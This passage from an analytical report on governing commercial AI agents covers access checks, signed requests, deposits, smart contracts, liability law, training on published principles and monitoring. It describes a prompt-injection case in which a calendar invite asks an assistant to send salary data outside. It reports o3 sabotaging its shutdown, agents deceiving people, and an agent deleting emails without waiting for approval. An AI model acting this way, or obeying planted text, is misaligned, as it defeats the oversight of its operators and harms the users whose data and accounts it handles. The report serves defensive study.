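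A check close to the model has more context than one close to the service, but it is easier to bypass. Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise her week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for her salary information to be sent to an outside address. A check in the coordinating software can refuse both the salary lookup and the email without recognising the line as an attack, because the task covered only reading the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. A gateway in front of the email service can check only that the token is valid and the address is outside, so it must either block all outside email or let this message through. However, only a check inside the email service is certain to run on a message that bypassed the coordinating software.

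They therefore recommend several layers. Commercial platforms already provide some of them. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, checks every call against the permissions of the agent's role, but those permissions don't reflect who the agent is working for or what that person asked it to do.

It is hard to know how much protection each design provides and how much useful work it prevents. Surapani and colleagues report that studies almost always omit the false-denial rate, the share of legitimate actions that a check refuses. Without that figure, a high protection score means little, because a check that refused everything would stop every attack. The office-file experiment was an exception, because it measured both forbidden transfers and the loss of utility.

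Checks also take time. A simple permission lookup takes microseconds, but a check that covers the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of each detail might take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds per check, 200 tool calls would take an extra 20 seconds. That hardly matters for a flour order, but operators of busier systems will be tempted to skip checks or reuse old results, and attackers can exploit either.

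### Declaring intent before each action

A permission specifies what an agent may do, but not why it is doing it. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that agents submit a short statement with every proposed action. The statement gives the action, its goal, the agent's reasoning, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and whether a person should decide. The enforcement component signs and logs the statement before checking the rules, so the agent can't invent an explanation afterwards. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft that expires in November 2026.

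Rules can take the statement into account. In two of Sato's examples, an agent can make a payment only if it attributes the payment to an instruction, and can close a booking only if it states a confidence of at least 0.8. Both conditions are easy to satisfy dishonestly, because the agent fills in the fields itself. A hijacked purchasing agent could order two tonnes of rye and enter "instruction" and 0.95. The number of earlier refusals is better evidence, because the enforcement component counts them from its own log. An operator could use that count to call in a person once an agent has tried the same forbidden action three times.

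After an action runs, the component compares the action's name with the name the agent declared. If they differ by even one character, the session stops until a person resolves the mismatch. Suppose the purchasing agent declares "ProcessPayment" and gives buying flour as its goal. If a fault or an attacker causes it to delete a file instead, the component will detect the mismatch. But it won't detect an error if the agent pays $1,800 instead of $180, or buys a pizza oven instead of flour, because the action is still "ProcessPayment".

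A match therefore shows only that the system carried out the type of action the agent announced. The rest of the statement could be false. Sato acknowledges this under the heading "IDP as Declaration, Not Proof".

The statements could be more useful to someone investigating later. If the agent gave its goal as comparing flour prices and then opened the customer file, an investigator would know where to start. The draft also has a reduced version for simple agents, which omits the goal and the reasoning and has the component record a default confidence of 0.5. Those entries would help an investigator much less.

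The log is only as trustworthy as the component that writes it. At the lowest of the draft's three levels, that component can be a library inside the agent's program, where a compromised agent might suppress an entry. The higher levels move the component to a separate process or to attested hardware.

### Gates that counterparties run

All these checks leave the flour merchant dependent on the software firm, which writes the rules and can switch them off. The merchant can instead run its own access check and accept orders only from agents it can identify. Websites have long screened visiting programs by their user-agent string, a short text in which a program gives its name. Any program can send any name, so a site that admits ChatGPT's agent on this basis will also admit a scraper that copies its string.

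DataDome, which sells bot protection, tested 698,214 websites with a false ChatGPT user-agent string and reported that 80% were not protected. The company profits from concern about this problem, and some of the sites may allow anyone to read their public pages. The test still shows that a claimed name is weak evidence of identity.

Impersonation also happens in practice. In February 2026, DataDome counted 16.4 million requests on its network that falsely claimed to come from Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT's agent. The crawler PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4%. By that count, at least 97% of the requests under each name were genuine, so a site that blocked them all would mostly block genuine requests. DataDome could count only the impostors it detected.

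Signed requests are better evidence. The agent's software signs each request with its operator's private key, and the website checks the signature before deciding what to allow. If the signature covers the site's address and the time, nobody can reuse a copied request on another site or a week later. Optimi's *Agent Spoofing*, a vendor's guide, recommends combining signatures with checks on the visitor's network address and different rules for different parts of a site. The flour merchant might let anyone read its price list but require a signature on orders.

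If the software firm signs for all its customers with one key, the merchant can't block one dishonest bakery without blocking all the firm's other customers. If the merchant accepts keys from only a few large companies, it will turn away a small firm's agent, even an honest one.

For payments, the buyer can sign as well. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a design from Indicio, a digital identity company, in which the user's signing key stays on her phone. To buy something, the agent requests a signed mandate from the phone. The mandate covers one amount, one seller and one transaction, so an attacker who took over the agent couldn't reuse it elsewhere. Indicio has shown an AI agent checking a person's credential, but dealings between two agents with no prior relationship are still a goal. Visa, Mastercard and Google are also developing payment schemes for agents.

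### Amazon against Perplexity

Access controls for identified agents work only if agents identify themselves, and their operators may prefer them to pass for human customers. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an agent that can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and later resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

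Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's site. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express article *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

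The main issue in the case was who had accessed Amazon's computers. Under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, Amazon has to show that Perplexity itself intentionally accessed them without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses in a year. The court reasoned that Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so users, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed the site. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

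On 10 September, the appeals court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the lower court. The appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its computer-hacking claims, so Rijo goes too far in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) by concluding that websites now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The court's reasoning also may not apply to an agent that shops for weeks without further direction from its user.

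The decision lifted an order against Perplexity but didn't require Amazon to admit every agent. For now, a website in the states the Ninth Circuit covers can't rely on anti-hacking law to keep out a user's agent, so technical access controls matter more.

The dispute also shows that an access control can serve its owner's commercial interests. Amazon cites security risks, while Perplexity says Amazon wants to exclude agents because they don't look at advertisements. A rule that admits only identified agents uses the same technology whether it protects customers from fraud or a shop from price comparison.

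### Harm that passes the checks

An agent can do harm through a series of actions, each of which the rules permit. Suppose the purchasing agent may reserve up to $190 of goods and cancel within a day. If it reserves a small mill's entire stock of rye every morning and cancels every evening, it can keep the rye from a rival bakery without spending anything. The operator can add a rule against this once someone has thought of it.

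Combining information raises the same problem. An agent with access to a calendar, a contact list and a delivery schedule may work out something that none of them reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms and found that, at best, they partly limited what an agent could learn this way.

A gate also enforces mistaken rules. If the price of flour doubles, a $200 limit will hold up routine orders until the owner changes it. Rules can conflict, too. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that may not send email but must alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. A system that always prioritizes the prohibition is predictable, but here it would stop the agent from alerting the contact. Hospitals handle some conflicts with "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open a patient's record without the usual permission. Some AI guardrail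 systems instead apply whichever rule most resembles the user's request, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Writing rules for every situation takes a lot of work, so some researchers have language models do it. In a system called Conseca, a model writes rules for the current task and an ordinary program enforces them strictly, though the model may write the wrong rules. Surapani and colleagues warn against letting an agent's own model write the rules that govern it, because a planted instruction could then widen the agent's permissions.

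Finally, a gate controls only the actions that pass through it. If the bakery's owner pastes her card number into a chat, an agent with a web browser can pay on a mill's own site, where the payment tool's limit doesn't apply. An agent that can install software may give itself new tools that no rules cover. People also bypass gates, especially slow ones. If approval for a new supplier takes a week, an employee may give the order and the company card to a personal chatbot that the software firm doesn't know about.

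## Deposits, contracts and legal responsibility

Deposits and contracts make a breach expensive but, unlike access controls, do not prevent it. They can therefore influence conduct that no program can check in advance, such as what a purchasing agent tells a flour merchant about a competing offer.

### How large a deposit must be

Suppose the software firm lodges a deposit of D dollars with the marketplace and forfeits it if the marketplace finds that the purchasing agent deceived a seller. A lie about a competing offer would gain the firm g dollars, and the marketplace would take the deposit after such a lie with probability p. A lie then costs pD on average, so lying doesn't pay if

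pD > g

If a lie is worth $50 and the marketplace catches one in five, the deposit must exceed $250. If it catches only one in ten, the deposit must exceed $500. Better records, such as dated copies of competing offers, can therefore greatly reduce the deposit needed by making lies easier to catch.

A deposit large enough for one deal may be too small for several at once. If the agent lies to ten mills on the same afternoon, before anyone complains, the firm gains $500 but can lose its deposit only once. If the marketplace has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each lie, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the deposit must exceed about $560. The marketplace could instead limit how many deals one deposit may back at a time.

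The marketplace will also punish some honest firms by mistake. If it does so with probability q, honesty costs qD on average, and only the difference between the two risks discourages lying:

(p − q)D > g

With q = 0.05, the deposit in the first example has to rise from $250 to about $333. An honest firm would lose almost $17 per deal on average, so a firm that earns $10 on a typical flour order would do better to leave the marketplace. As q approaches p, the required deposit grows without limit, so a marketplace that judges complaints badly can't compensate by demanding larger deposits.

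It also matters who receives a forfeited deposit. If the seller who complained gets all of it, the flour merchant could gain $333 from a false complaint about a $240 order. If the marketplace keeps it, the marketplace profits from finding firms guilty. The marketplace could avoid both problems by paying the seller only its proven loss and giving the rest to charity.

### Expulsion and the cost of a new identity

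A good record can work like a deposit. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as a valuable asset that agents can put up as collateral, even in brief encounters with strangers. A firm that the marketplace expels loses the profit it would have earned there, which we can call V. But if the firm can return under a new identity at a cost of R, it will do so whenever R is smaller than V. Expulsion therefore costs it only the smaller of the two, and it deters a lie only if

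p × min(V, R) > g

Suppose future trade is worth $5,000 to the firm, but after expulsion it can return under a new registration. The registration costs $10, and the new account must spend a month on small orders, which costs another $90 in lost profit. Expulsion therefore costs the firm $100 rather than $5,000. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected penalty is $20, which is less than the $50 gain from lying. The expected penalty would be the same if future trade were worth $1 million, because the firm could still return for $100.

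The marketplace could add a deposit. With R at $100, a deposit above $150 would be enough, because one fifth of the combined $250 is $50. The marketplace could also lengthen the trial period for new accounts, though this would burden honest newcomers too. Where identities cost a few cents, as in the ERC-8004 registries, the threat of expulsion is almost no deterrent.

### A prisoner's dilemma with deposits

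Often both sides of a deal can cheat. The flour merchant may use a selling agent, which could send the agreed flour or a cheaper grade. The purchasing agent could pay as agreed or invent a fault and demand a refund. In this example, each side gets 3 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

| | Seller cooperates | Seller cheats |
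|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the seller cooperates, the buyer gets 5 by cheating and 3 by cooperating. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1 by cheating and 0 by cooperating. Either way, the buyer does better by cheating, and so does the seller, so both cheat and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

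Now let each side lodge a deposit D that it always forfeits if it cheats:

| | Seller cooperates | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − D |
| Buyer cheats | 5 − D, 0 | 1 − D, 1 − D |

The buyer prefers to cooperate with an honest seller if 3 > 5 − D, or D > 2, and with a cheating seller if 0 > 1 − D, or D > 1. Any deposit above 2 makes cooperation the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the other side does. Both sides then cooperate and get their deposits back, so the only cost is having the money tied up.

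With a deposit between 1 and 2, each side wants to cheat only if the other cooperates, so each gains by convincing the other that it will cheat regardless. If D = 1.5, for example, cheating an honest partner still yields 3.5, against 3 for cooperating, but mutual cheating leaves each side with −0.5. Imperfect detection also raises the deposit needed to deter cheating. If only one breach in five leads to forfeiture, the deposit must exceed 10.

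Neither side will want to lodge a deposit alone. If only the buyer does, the seller cheats and the buyer gets 0, which is worse than the 1 it would get with no deposits. Each side therefore needs a commitment that binds it only if the other commits too, which is in effect a two-party assurance contract.

### Smart contracts and programs that read each other

A marketplace can collect a deposit from each side and, if only one arrives, return it. Agents on the open internet, which Reid and colleagues describe as having no central governing authority, may have no intermediary that both sides trust. One substitute is a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out as its code specifies.

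For a flour order, the contract could give both agents until noon on Monday to send their deposits, and return the money if either misses the deadline. When proof of delivery arrives, the contract pays the merchant and returns both deposits. Neither side can change the code afterwards unless the code allows it. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) cites experiments in which learning agents coordinated well in many games once they could make contracts. It also asks whether the agents would still coordinate well with real devices, which have security flaws absent from the games.

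A smart contract responds to events such as a payment or a missed deadline. In program equilibrium, a concept from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, each player submits a program that can base its choice on the other program's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and cheats otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that cheats, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium without a deposit, a court or any future dealings. Two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium.

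The program is fragile, because two players with the same intentions will cheat each other if their programs differ by a single space. A program could instead simulate the other and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. In 2018 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program cooperate immediately with a small probability and simulate otherwise, so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. If that probability is 5%, an opponent that always cheats gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

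These results assume that reading a program reveals what it will do. Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that this assumption fits modern AI poorly, because training produces systems that are about as hard to read as brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a small worm and still can't explain most of its behaviour. The flour merchant could download every weight of the agent's model and be no better able to predict its next message. Even a readable agent might have changed something in its surroundings before the inspection, for example by setting up a second program to act for it later.

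Leskelä considers two substitutes for readable code. A far more powerful system could act as an arbitrator and judge whether each agent means to keep its word, though running it might cost more than the extra trade was worth. Agents could also pass trust along a chain, with one that can't assess a stranger relying on a third that knows them both. Both ideas are sketches for much more advanced AI. For present-day agents, applying program equilibrium to the ordinary software around the model is more practical. The purchasing agent's software could reveal the bakery's true price limit only if attestation showed that the seller's software followed the same rule.

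### When a binding promise goes wrong

A smart contract can act only on data that reaches the blockchain. It can confirm that $240 has moved between two accounts, but not that the sacks contain rye. For facts outside the blockchain, it has to rely on an oracle, which is a person or device that reports them. A courier's scanner can report that a parcel arrived, but not what was in it. An inspector could open the sacks, but if $10,000 depends on the report, a dishonest merchant can afford to offer the inspector $1,000. Using several inspectors makes bribery more expensive and inspection slower. None of the inspectors could tell whether the purchasing agent lied during the negotiation.

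The agent may also stop running before it has kept its promise. The contract can treat silence as a breach, so that the merchant receives the deposit if the agent misses Friday's deadline. But if the agent malfunctions, an operator who would lose $2,000 by shutting it down may leave it running. An exception for emergency shutdowns would help, but a dishonest operator could claim an emergency to get out of a bad bargain.

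An agent can make a commitment by mistake. If it reads "40 kg" as "40 sacks", the contract will pay for 40 sacks. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs private dispute proceedings, lists faulty code and bad outside data among the causes of such disputes. The AAA's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* explains that usually nobody can reverse the original transaction, though a settlement or court order can require a new one to return the money. The bakery would first have to find out who received it. A one-hour right to cancel would catch many errors, but the merchant couldn't rely on the order until the hour had passed.

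A commitment can also work as intended and harm other people. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are flour mills, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. A deposit above 2 then makes a price-fixing agreement stable, and bakeries pay more for flour. In the Cournot experiment, firms often divided the market without any way to exchange promises, and a deposit contract would remove their remaining temptation to undercut each other. Leskelä points out that commitments also make threats more effective. An extortionist could write a program that publishes a bakery's customer list at noon unless the owner pays, and give up the power to stop it. Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements and extortion threats, but a blockchain will run them like any other program.

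### Hardware that locks in its owner

An operator could also give up control of its own computers for a time. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could block work that broke a chosen set of rules. Tampering with the enclosure would wipe the chips' secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner alone or to a larger group, up to a quorum of states.

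An owner could use the design to make a binding commitment by loading a ruleset and giving up the power to change it for a fixed time, such as 90 days. With ordinary attestation, the flour merchant can verify which program is running now. The lock would also give the merchant reason to expect the same program next month. If the ruleset allowed only the program that blocks undocumented claims about competing offers, the software firm couldn't remove that check halfway through a three-month supply contract, even if the price of flour doubled.

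Petrie and colleagues designed the system mainly for rivalry between states, where a typical rule might limit the computing power used to train a model. They are confident that some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain, and early versions might be less secure. Like an attestation report, the lock covers only one machine, and the software firm could still negotiate from another. Updates are another weak point because, under the proposal, chips might have to install new built-in software about every three months to keep working, and whoever controls those updates might be able to change the rules early. If nobody could change them early, a rule with a mistake would stay in force until the 90 days were up.

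### Who feels the penalty

So far the example has assumed that the software firm both gains from its agent's lies and pays for them. In practice, the bakery gets the cheaper flour and the firm loses the deposit. The firm then has a reason to restrain the agent, which has nothing to lose itself, but the bakery's owner still has a reason to tell it to bargain harder.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the law will need to impose consequences on AI agents as well as on people. They compare AI agents to employees. If an employee of a large shop commits a murder for his own reasons, punishing only the shop makes little sense, because he knew his plans and could easily have stopped himself. They believe AI agents likewise make decisions that nobody reviews, in pursuit of goals that nobody fully chose. If an agent responds to costs when it plans a task, it should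 respond to legal penalties too, whether or not it feels anything. The Cournot experiment gives this some support, since collusion fell when a program imposed fines.

A penalty works only if it reaches the agent that misbehaved. In one of the article's examples, Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If the twins share all their goals, either can confess for the other, who then carries on. The right way to assign penalties therefore depends on which agents share goals, and this is very hard to find out with AI agents. In another example, a home assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults models from other companies and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time investigators arrive, some of the agents involved no longer exist.

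Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which lets investigators trace an action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which lets them pick out a lasting agent with coherent goals. They propose to create both with an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners' names would be on record, and its AI manager would have a secret key, which it could use to issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat every action with a valid signature as the A-corp's own, so the A-corp could not blame a rogue sub-agent.

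Thin identity follows because each signature can be traced to an A-corp, and each A-corp to its owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. If the purchasing agent ran an A-corp with $3,000 in its account, a $500 judgment for deceiving a seller would leave it less money to pursue its goals. A sensible manager would therefore share its key only with agents whose goals matched its own. Managers that chose badly would lose their A-corps' money, and those A-corps would close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with steady goals, and nobody would have to determine how many AIs each one contained.

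### Objections to the A-corp

The theory depends on agents caring what happens to the A-corp after the current task, and there is little evidence that they do. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal payoffs. They also cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy of them existed, which suggests some treat copies as a continuation of themselves. But their behavior also changed with small differences in wording, so it is a weak basis for predicting how an agent would protect a company's assets over several years.

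Selection also has a drawback, because a badly run A-corp may injure many people before it fails. The A-corps that survive will be the profitable ones, including those that cheat without getting caught. Competition would therefore favour lawful conduct only where the expected penalty for cheating exceeded the gain, which is the same condition that applies to deposits.

That condition is harder to meet because the article, like Werbach's registration proposal, favours limited liability. An A-corp with $40 left can't lose more than $40, so no fine can deter it from a lie that earns $50. Courts could make owners pay if the owners had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud. Owners might also set up a new A-corp for each risky deal. The article argues in a footnote that registration and start-up capital would make this costly, but it doesn't set a minimum amount. If a new A-corp cost $100,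 the penalty of closing one would have the same limit as the penalty of expulsion from the marketplace. Werbach's compulsory bond would help, but only at his highest tier.

Other scholars doubt the whole approach. LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would register wherever the rules were weakest, which Arbel and colleagues would address by making registration a condition of access to American markets and computing power. Desai and Riedl want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents. Herbosch thinks current agents depend too much on human help to justify treating them as legal persons, an observation Arbel and colleagues call dated.

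The article also discusses the fear that a capable AI might behave well only until it had enough money and power to stop doing so. It replies that A-corps would keep their wealth where courts could seize it, and that other A-corps would defend a legal order they profited from. This may discourage petty crime, but it assumes that the courts remain stronger than the AI, while the fear is about an AI that has become too powerful for the courts to control.

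### Holding operators to their declarations

Existing law can hold the people behind an agent responsible for what it does. Nearly every American state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Businesses have also had little success in denying responsibility for their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

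A declared principle is easiest to enforce as a contract term. If the software firm promises sellers that its agent will keep dated copies of competing offers, a seller who loses money because the agent didn't keep them can claim damages. Agreed penalties are less certain to be enforced, because American courts generally reject a sum that is unreasonably large compared with the loss. Yet to deter lying, a marketplace that catches one lie in five needs a deposit of more than five times the gain from a lie. If the marketplace already holds the deposit, the firm would have to sue to recover it, and could challenge an amount far above any plausible loss.

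Agency law determines when one party's acts bind another. If the agent orders $900 of flour despite its $200 limit, the bakery may still have to pay under the doctrine of apparent authority if the bakery's owner had led the merchant to believe that the agent could place such orders. A merchant who had seen a credential with the $200 limit could hardly claim to believe that. Arbel and colleagues observe that sellers today often can't see such limits, and that public digital permissions would remove much of the doubt. Who finally bears the $700 excess depends on the bakery's contract with the software firm, and the firm's standard terms may well put the risk on the bakery.

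Arbel and colleagues accept that owners and operators should often be liable, but say this achieves nothing when nobody could in practice have prevented the harm. That goes too far, because an operator that must pay for every loss has a reason to run fewer agents, give them less authority and buy insurance, even if it can't supervise each message. Arbel and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that the operator may be bankrupt, abroad or impossible to find. An A-corp with money in its account would help the victim then, but so would a deposit or compulsory insurance.

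A false public declaration can be unlawful in itself. American law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, and it expects firms to have a reasonable basis for factual claims when they make them. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000 to settle.

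The firm's legal responsibility depends heavily on how the purchasing agent's three rules are worded. If the profile promises that orders above $200 need approval and the firm has built no such check, the claim is false from the first day. The promise not to share customer data would be deceptive if the firm knew that the agent sent names to an advertising company. A single leak despite careful testing would be harder to call deceptive, though a promise with no exceptions weakens the firm's defense. "I will deal honestly with sellers" is so general that a court might dismiss it as a boast nobody relies on. It is also addressed to businesses, which consumer law protects less. A deceived merchant would usually have to show that it relied on a false statement and lost money, and a broken promise counts as a false statement only if the firm never meant to keep it.

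European Union law is more specific. Under a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a business misleads consumers if it claims to be bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, provided the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. A marketplace's code for agents could fall under this rule only if it contained precise duties, rather than just an aspiration to honesty.

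These laws give firms a reason to publish vague principles, or none, because claimants can use precise ones against them. Sellers can correct this by refusing to deal with agents whose operators won't commit to anything specific.

### The Legal Context Protocol

To enforce a promise, a seller has to show which terms applied to the deal. The AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* points out that payment systems record what a buyer paid and identity systems record who acted, but neither records the terms, the governing law or how the parties will settle a dispute. The AAA helped launch the protocol as an open standard in June 2026, with contributions from organisations including Google, IBM and Wayfair.

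The flour merchant would place a small file at a fixed location on its website. According to the research firm Four Pillars, the file has only one required entry, a link to the merchant's terms. The link must use a secure connection, so the website's certificate shows which domain published the terms. Four Pillars compares the file to robots.txt, the file that sets out which of a website's pages visiting programs may read. The purchasing agent would read the merchant's file, download the terms and decide whether to order.

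The merchant chooses the level of assurance. In a pre-launch version of the Legal Context Protocol, *Level 1* treats going ahead with the deal as consent and requires no signature. The merchant could then quietly replace the terms, and the bakery would have no proof of the earlier text unless its agent had kept a copy. A more demanding setup in the protocol adds a hash of the terms, a requirement to accept them explicitly, and details of how and where disputes are handled. The parties can attach the hash to the payment record so both can later prove which text applied.

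The merchant could turn a declared principle into a duty by including a term such as "A buyer that cites a competing offer must produce a dated copy within 14 days." If an agent accepted this term, the merchant would have a much clearer claim than it would under a general promise of honesty on the agent's public profile. The protocol doesn't prescribe any terms or require arbitration. The AAA earns fees from disputes and would benefit if more contracts named it, but it has no seat on the committee that governs the protocol.

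A court may still have to decide whether the bakery agreed to anything, because a technical standard can't settle whether an agent's decision to go ahead counts as its owner's consent. The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't solve the problem of agents inventing facts, making mistakes or exceeding their authority. Disputes still go to the ordinary legal system or to whatever procedure the parties chose. The AAA now offers a cheaper procedure for some business disputes that can be argued entirely on paper. An AI system analyses the documents and a human arbitrator decides. Even that may cost more than the merchant could recover on a $240 flour order.

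## Comparison with training, monitoring and regulation

A merchant who can't afford to enforce a promise over a $240 flour order would rather deal with an agent that keeps its promises without enforcement. AI developers try to train such agents, developers and operators monitor agents at work, and governments regulate the developers. These approaches address some failures that registration and credentials miss, but the merchant can't use any of them to identify the agent they are dealing with.

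### Training a model on published principles

A prompt gives principles to a model that has already been trained, whereas training adjusts a model's weights until it tends to behave as the principles describe. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec are two prominent documents that set out such principles.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of the company's training process and says that the document gives reasons for its instructions. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. To create data, a developer might have a model write thousands of conversations in which an assistant admits that it has no competing offer, and then train the new model to imitate them. To rank responses, the developer has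 the model answer the same request several times, compares the answers with the document and makes the better ones more likely. After training, the model no longer needs the document in its prompt. The purchasing agent would keep whatever honesty its model had learned even if the software firm deleted all three rules from the prompt.

OpenAI's Model Spec is largely about whose instructions take priority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" that gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, with higher levels prevailing in a conflict. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the hard rules, which forbid, for example, helping to cause catastrophic harm. Most other policies are defaults, including truthfulness, which only an explicit instruction can override. A merchant who reads the Model Spec therefore learns how the model behaves before anyone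 customises it, but not what the software firm's private prompt has changed.

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell whether a behaviour is intended or faulty. *Claude's Constitution* covers only general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. OpenAI usually aims to keep the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do.

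Neither company claims that its models always comply. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach the opposite and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained agents to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A model trained only on negotiations in which the other side checks every claim might likewise learn to avoid only lies that someone could check.

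### How closely models follow their principles

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. In one conversation, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model complies only if it writes one haiku. The purchasing agent faces the same kind of conflict when the bakery's owner asks for something the software firm has forbidden.

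GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies using the Model Spec, the conversation and a short, researcher-checked description of what compliance meant in that case. It scored each reply five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The two newest models tested, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, complied in 84% and 87%.

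A model that scores 87% fails about 77 of the 596 conversations. This does not measure its failure rate in ordinary use, because Guo and Wolfe did not weight the conversations by how common or important they were. The model that did the grading also received the highest score. It may have favoured its own reading of the document, although Guo and Wolfe checked the grading method against human judgements. With 596 conversations, each of the top scores has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the difference between 87% and 89% could be due to chance. GPT-4o's low score is partly due to changes made to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the model.

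The flour merchant can learn little about agents from the test, which covers everyday text conversations and leaves out tool use and attempts to trick the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined conduct closer to an agent's in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*. GPT-5's average rate of covert, deceptive actions across 24 simulated environments was about half of o3's. Apollo had suspected that GPT-5 behaved better when it remarked that it was being tested, but found no consistent link within individual environments.

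Agents still break plain instructions. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, describes a researcher at Meta who told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails from her inbox. The brief also cites an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In 19 of the report's 122 cases, agents took unauthorised actions outside the limits of the test, and some of these agents tried to deceive real people.

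Developers run many of these tests on their own models. In the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models (OpenAI, 2025). Testing by a competitor makes flattering results less likely. But even a perfect score would help the merchant only if the purchasing agent ran on the tested model. The merchant has to trust both the developer's account of the model and the software firm's account of the agent.

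### Monitoring agents at work

A monitor, usually another language model, checks what an agent does while it is running. It may read the agent's actions and messages, and sometimes its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts). An access control applies a rule to each proposed action, whereas a monitor can assess a whole series of actions and what the agent is trying to do. For example, it might detect an agent that reserves a mill's rye and cancels the reservation every day, even if no rule forbids this trick.

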